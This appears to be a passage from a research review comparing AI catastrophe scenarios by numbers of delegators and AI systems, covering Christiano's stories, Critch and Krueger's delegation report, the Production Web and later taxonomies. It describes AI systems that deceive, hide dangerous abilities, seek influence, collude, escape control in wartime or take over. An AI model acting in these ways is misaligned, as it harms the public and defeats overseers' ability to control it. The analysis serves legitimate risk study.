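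Elections are the most obvious way for people to take back what they have delegated to AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute the gains, especially to people who lose their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* had already questioned how much such rights would be worth once politicians relied on AI to explain the law and draft new ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that each time a government bypasses human judgment because it is slow, people get less practice at exercising it. They may keep the right to overrule AI systems but lack the expertise or standing to do so.

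In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected that such accounts portray people as too passive. He argued that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but ignore feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike over the use of AI, among other things. Many of the workers who now stand to lose their jobs are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička imagined a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the new economy, and a resistance movement of people it has pushed out.

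His historical examples are only partly reassuring, since the machine-breakers had little lasting success. Kulveit and colleagues also addressed the prospect of revolt, arguing that a government with automated police and surveillance could stop a protest before it grew and wouldn't need the strikers' work. That argument is weaker for the years before the police and the economy are fully automated, when workers can still withhold labor the government needs.

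Jedlička also expected countries to follow different paths. The European Union might protect workers better than the United States does, and China's government might control AI more tightly for its own reasons. If so, people could lose influence in one country and keep it in another. Kulveit and colleagues feared that the countries that held back would then become weaker, leaving the most powerful economies where people had the least say.

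## Sorting the stories by number of delegators and systems

Most of these stories mention many people and many machines, but the failure may not depend on there being many of either. For each case, the table shows who delegates to how many systems, whether the systems obey, and whether the failure would still happen with only one delegator or only one system. The entries are interpretations, because few of the writers address these questions directly. The first 12 rows are cases described in 2019, and the rest are for comparison.

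| Case | Delegators | AI systems | Obedient? | With one delegator? | With one system? | Kind, as told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one machine | One laboratory | One | No | Yes | Yes | single/single |
| Christiano's measurable goals | Companies, police forces, states | Millions | No | Yes | Yes | multi/multi |
| Christiano's influence-seekers | Companies, armies, states | Many | No | Yes | Yes, but without a cascade | multi/multi |
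| Dai's propaganda | Parties or governments | Several | Yes | Yes | Yes | multi/multi |
| Dai's private utopias | Groups of settlers | Several | Yes | Yes | Yes | multi/multi |
| Dai's merging economies | Companies and countries | Many, then one | Not in the end | Only as a takeover by one machine | Only as a takeover by one machine | multi/multi at first |
| Dai's frozen values | AI owners | Several | Yes | Yes | Yes | multi/multi |
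| Saunders's bad bargain | Several owners | Several | Yes | No | Yes | multi/multi |
| Manheim's accidental steering | One or more | Several | Yes | Yes | No | single/multi or multi/multi |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe's missile tracking | One government | One | Yes | Yes, if it has a rival | Yes | single/single |
| The Uber crash | One company | One | Yes | Yes | Yes | single/single |
| Drexler's connected services | Many users | Many | Separately yes, together perhaps not | Yes | No | multi/multi |
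| Christiano's failing sensors (2021) | Companies and states | Many | No | Yes | Probably | multi/multi |
| Critch's Production Web (2021) | Company boards | Many | Disputed | Less likely | Less likely | multi/multi |
| Critch's flash war (2021) | Two governments | Two | Tries to, but malfunctions | Yes, if it has a rival | Yes, if people retaliate | multi/multi |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Companies, states, individuals | Many | Mostly | Yes | Probably | multi/multi |
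| The flash crash of 2010 | Trading firms | Many | Apparently | Perhaps | No | multi/multi |
| The Hugging Face attack of 2026 | One company | About 1,200 | No | Yes | No | single/multi |

Eight of the 12 cases from 2019, as originally told, involve multiple delegators and multiple systems (multi/multi). But only Saunders's bargain clearly needs more than one delegator, and only accidental steering and the connected services clearly need more than one system. No case in the whole table clearly needs both. The many-to-many reading therefore describes the setting of the 2019 stories better than it describes the cause of the failure.

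This is a demanding test, though, because extra delegators can cause many failures even if similar failures also happen without them. In these stories, extra delegators mostly matter because they make it harder to switch the systems off. Suppose each government that sees the danger has an 80% chance of switching its systems off. If ten governments must do so and each decides independently, the chance that all ten will is only about 11%.

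### Entries that could go either way

The missile-tracking case and the flash war both need two parties, but only one party has to delegate to an AI system. In the missile-tracking case, one government delegates to one AI system that works perfectly, so the case is single/single, like the commuter with a navigation app. But it is dangerous only because a rival state, which may have no AI, might strike first for fear of losing its missiles. The flash war has two delegators as Critch told it, but one country's faulty system could start the same war against a country whose officers retaliate by hand.

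Saunders's bargain is the reverse, because it needs at least two owners to stake control on their forecasts but only one AI, which they could share. In their chapter on several people delegating to one system, Critch and Krueger discuss the underlying problem of how to make plans for people who disagree about the facts.

Dai's story of merging economies is hard to classify because the numbers of delegators and systems change as it goes on. It begins with many owners and many systems. If the systems merge but the owners keep their shares, it becomes multi/single. If a supreme leader takes control of the merged system, it becomes single/single. If that system then turns on everybody, nobody is really delegating any more.

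Whether the influence-seekers story needs many systems depends on what counts as the same failure. People could lose control to one system, but a cascade in which one failure sets off the next needs many. Christiano and Critch never agreed on whether the systems in the Production Web are obedient.

### How Critch and Krueger sorted catastrophes

Critch and Krueger used a different scheme for their own scenarios, starting from what they called "prepotent" AI. Deploying such an AI would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. If humanity couldn't survive the change, they called the AI misaligned as well.

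They then sorted the ways in which people might deploy such a technology. In Type 1a, uncoordinated development, no single development team is mainly responsible for the technology. The other four types assume one team, which might fail to recognise how powerful its technology is (1b), fail to recognise that it is misaligned (1c), see it deployed against its wishes (1d), or deploy it on purpose (1e). A further group covers social conditions that make these events more likely, including economic displacement (2b) and human enfeeblement (2c).

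This scheme counts developers, while the four kinds of delegation count delegators. Ten banks that rent one supplier's model are ten delegators, but only one team built the model. A government that buys systems from five laboratories is one delegator, and if those systems combined into something dangerous, the case could still be Type 1a.

In the Type 1a example, one group runs an AI system that manages a platform for developing machine learning. The system isn't prepotent because it lacks some important ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies the missing ability, and the system finds and uses it. Each group might have known the risk and carried on because its own incentives favoured doing so, much as countries do with carbon emissions. This resembles Manheim's accidental steering, where each fishing fleet's catch is harmful only when combined with the others', except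 that here the actions of several groups make a single system dangerous.

Type 2b is closest to the Production Web. Idealistic people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous corporations supply them with raw materials from mining, oil and forestry. Eventually the corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, who then have nothing to trade for influence over it. By default, the economy's waste or its use of resources would make the Earth unlivable. Critch and Krueger treated this as a route to Type 1a, because no one in particular would be responsible for the machine economy as a whole.

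Christiano's first story also has companies that nobody can control, but people lose control there through manipulation and deception. In Type 2b, people could have no bargaining power even if they understood exactly what was happening.

Type 2c also partly resembles Christiano's first story. In Type 2c, people become physically or mentally weaker because machines do so much for them, and they may then mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. Critch and Krueger suggested tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills to catch a decline early. In Christiano's story, people lose influence because machine reasoning improves faster than theirs, which could happen even if all of those measures held steady or rose. The number of AI systems doesn't matter much for enfeeblement, since a population could depend as heavily on one assistant as on 50.

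Parts of Christiano's second story appear under types that assume a single team. Under Type 1b, Critch and Krueger warned that a selection process might favour systems that hide abilities people would consider dangerous, whether or not the systems intend to deceive anyone. Christiano similarly argued that training can select influence-seekers because they look well behaved. Type 1d includes a technology that becomes deadly because a war or another disaster has weakened humanity, although the technology itself has not changed. The breakdown in Christiano's story also comes when society is already weakened.

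### What was new in 2020

Much of the material therefore already existed in 2019, and Dai's list included an entry for many humans and many AIs. Critch and Krueger counted people and machines separately and made the many-to-many case a subject for technical research.

Only four of the programme's 29 research directions concern several people and several systems. Twelve concern one person and one system, eight concern one person and several systems, and five concern several people and one system. One of the four is about how much computing power or other capacity a research group must have before outsiders should inspect its work. Another is about AI that can follow the unwritten rules of a society. When two self-driving cars meet, for example, each has to protect its own passenger without endangering the other car, and thousands of them together have to avoid causing a traffic jam. A third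 is about how to stop one owner from modifying a system in a way that endangers everyone else.

The remaining direction, "human-compatible equilibria", bears most directly on the Production Web. Critch and Krueger imagined Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in getting sites to rank highly in Google's search results, so she hires one to design her blog's layout. Then she lets it choose the headlines, and eventually write the posts. Alice's role as a writer isn't stable, because at each step she does better by handing over more of it. The research problem is to find roles in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine. People are at a disadvantage if they are slower or make worse decisions, and also because nobody can inspect a human mind the way they can inspect a program.

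An invented example shows what such a role would need. Two firms each employ a human negotiator and earn 10 a week. If one firm switches to an AI negotiator, it earns 14 and the other earns 6. If both switch, each earns 9, because their machines spend so much effort outmanoeuvring each other. Each firm does better by switching, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up poorer. If a regulator charges 5 a week for using an AI negotiator, a firm that switches alone gets 9 instead of 10, and one that switches after its rival gets 4 instead of 6, so both firms keep their human negotiators.

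Each AI negotiator in this example does exactly what its owner wants. A single owner of both firms would compare the totals, 20 and 18, and keep the people. The loss therefore depends on having two owners and two systems, which makes it a clearer case of many-to-many failure than any of the 2019 stories.

Critch also argued for starting this research early. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes his argument, from the podcast about the report, that companies can't sell a powerful system until it does what a customer wants, which gives them a commercial reason to solve the problem of one person and one system. But as soon as they solve it, the technology spreads through the economy, and there is no time left to prepare for many owners and many systems. On this view, progress on intent alignment makes the many-to-many problem arrive sooner. Christiano's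 2021 reply to Critch suggests the counterargument that obedient systems would also help people see the problem coming.

### Did one lead to the other?

The delegation report came out 15 months after Christiano's post. Its acknowledgements thank him, among others, for conversations about existential risk that each lasted at least three hours. The reference list includes some of his work from 2016 and 2017, such as a paper on training AI from human preferences, but not *What failure looks like*.

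The list also gives the dates on which Critch and Krueger consulted some web pages, including one in December 2017 and another in May 2018, so they were probably gathering material for the report well before Christiano's post appeared. The dates don't show when they thought of the four kinds of delegation. Christiano may have influenced them in conversation, but the documents look more like the work of people who knew each other and developed similar ideas separately.

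They credited Alan Turing with the idea that a machine economy could become unstoppable. In a 1951 lecture, Turing expected thinking machines to improve by talking to one another and eventually to take control. The passage they quoted describes many machines, but no owners or trade. They also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than anyone will buy. Wiener's factory fails in the same way as Christiano's companies and police forces, but with one owner and one machine.

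Critch gave a longer list of forerunners in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It includes research on AI companies that cut safety to win a race, and the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of companies that run without people and gradually disregard human values. It also includes Zwetsloot and Dafoe and the report's own Type 2b, but again not Christiano's post.

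One forerunner falls between Christiano's view and Critch's. In 2020, Katja Grace imagined a businessman, Bob, whose AI makes his company a success and also gains influence over the long-term future for its own purposes. Grace summed this up as "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Bob benefits in the short run, and the later harm falls on everyone else. Grace thought this outcome needed both a careless Bob and a misaligned AI, so neither alone was to blame.

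### People and changes that the four kinds miss

The people who suffer most in these stories often haven't delegated anything. Critch and Krueger's four labels are based only on the numbers of delegators and systems, so they leave out the residents whose complaints disappear, the voters who hear the propaganda and the state that fears for its missiles. A failure can have the same label whether it harms ten bystanders or eight billion. Critch and Krueger did consider bystanders in their discussion. They wanted outsiders to be able to inspect powerful systems, and they noted that a self-driving car implicitly serves many people besides its passenger.

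Delegation can also happen in chains. Suppose 100,000 workers pay into a pension fund, whose managers choose a company's board. The board puts an AI in charge of the company, and that AI hires 50 others. There could be one delegator or 100,000, and one system or 51, depending on where we start and stop counting. The last link is especially hard to classify because an AI is the delegator, and the four kinds allow only for human delegators. In a footnote in the report, Critch and Krueger ask whether System A makes the Earth unlivable if it builds System B and System B does so. They leave the question open.

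The labels don't show how likely copies of one model are to fail together. They can also stay the same when people lose what Critch and Krueger call control. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order and find that nothing happens. The case is still multi/multi because there are as many leaders and machines as there were the day before.

Their multiplicity thesis explains how one owner and one system turn into many. They said less about the opposite change, which Dai feared. They did warn that an unexpected coalition of AI systems could take power from humanity. They also thought that if the relations between powerful systems proved too complicated to make safe, researchers could advise the world to build at most one such system, which could make the change Dai feared a deliberate policy.

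### Bad futures that people survive

Critch and Krueger confined their report to human extinction for practical reasons. People can agree on what extinction is and that it would be bad, but they would argue endlessly about which other futures count as catastrophes. The report therefore leaves out Nick Bostrom's category of futures in which humanity survives but never achieves much of what it could have. Critch still wanted people to work on these dangers and suggested the name "societal-scale risks" for them.

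This excludes Christiano's first story as he wrote it, which ends with human values surviving as one weak force among many. It also excludes Dai's disappointing utopias and a lasting dictatorship with an obedient AI. Christiano later conceded that a robot takeover might soon follow the ending of his first story, but this would bring the story closer to the report's subject only if the takeover killed everyone.

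Critch and Krueger also mention a type of extinction that seems important for many-to-many delegation, in which AI leads humanity to extinction although people could prevent it at every point along the way. They acknowledge that this might be very important, but make it only a minor part of their report. It might happen if rival companies kept obedient systems that any board could switch off, and every board waited for the others to do so first.

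### Owners who disagree

The 2019 stories have the opposite weakness. They describe bad outcomes short of extinction in some detail, but apart from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, they contain little about delegators who fight each other. In Christiano's second story, a war is mainly an opportunity for machines to escape human control. Dai's countries compete for growth, and his propagandists presumably have opponents, but he doesn't describe what any of them want from each other or how they might settle their disputes.

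Critch and Krueger discussed such conflicts in more detail. They considered a war between AI systems that destroys the conditions people need to live, and asked whether other systems could detect the conflict and enforce peace. They also suggested ways to make rivals less dangerous to each other. For example, two institutes that distrust each other could give each other some control over how they use a new AI technology. A simple version is a system that won't run until several people have entered their passwords.

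Shared control becomes riskier as more people share it. If every owner can shut a system down, and each has a 2% chance of doing so by mistake in any month, a system with five owners has about a 10% chance of a needless shutdown each month. With 50 owners, the chance is about 64%. Critch and Krueger recognised that owners might shut a system down so often that it became useless. They also warned that a malicious owner could threaten to shut down a system that society depends on.

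Critch's 2021 post added a slow war to the flash war. Each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to kill the other side's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left, and this could happen even if the robots obey every order.

### Later ways of sorting the stories

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at leading organisations in AI safety and governance in August 2020, two months after the delegation report, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have happened. The options were a takeover by a single superintelligence, each of Christiano's two stories, a war that AI helped to cause, deliberate misuse, and "other".

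The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". On average, respondents gave 18% to Christiano's first story, 16% to his second, and 16% to the older scenario of a single superintelligence, so his two stories together got about twice the probability of the older one. Individual answers varied widely, and according to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less. The question assumed that a catastrophe had already happened, so these figures don't measure how likely one is.

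The questionnaire distinguished between one machine and many, but it had no question about the number of owners. A respondent who feared that obedient systems with different owners would together ruin the world had no obvious option except "other", unless they expected a war.

In 2021, researchers compared several of these stories by how fast AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. They put both of Christiano's stories and the main Production Web story among the slow scenarios with many systems. They found the mildest misalignment in Christiano's first story, where the systems pursue something fairly close to what people want. They found worse misalignment in the Production Web, where companies pursue output without regard to human approval, and the worst of the three in the influence-seekers, whose goals could be almost anything. The researchers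 treated the Production Web as a failure of alignment, as Christiano does, and didn't count delegators.

A 2023 taxonomy by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sorts large-scale risks by who is accountable for them. Its first type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers AI that many people create together, so that no one is uniquely accountable for building or using it. The Production Web is one example. Like Type 1a, this category depends on how responsibility is divided and can include both obedient and disobedient systems.

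*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) concentrates on relations between the AI systems. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, where systems with compatible goals fail to work together; conflict between systems with different goals; and collusion, where systems cooperate in ways people don't want. The bank whose 300 copies all lend in the same town is a case of miscoordination, the flash war is a conflict, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face colluded. The bank and OpenAI were each the only delegator, so miscoordination and collusion can happen even when all the systems work for one owner.
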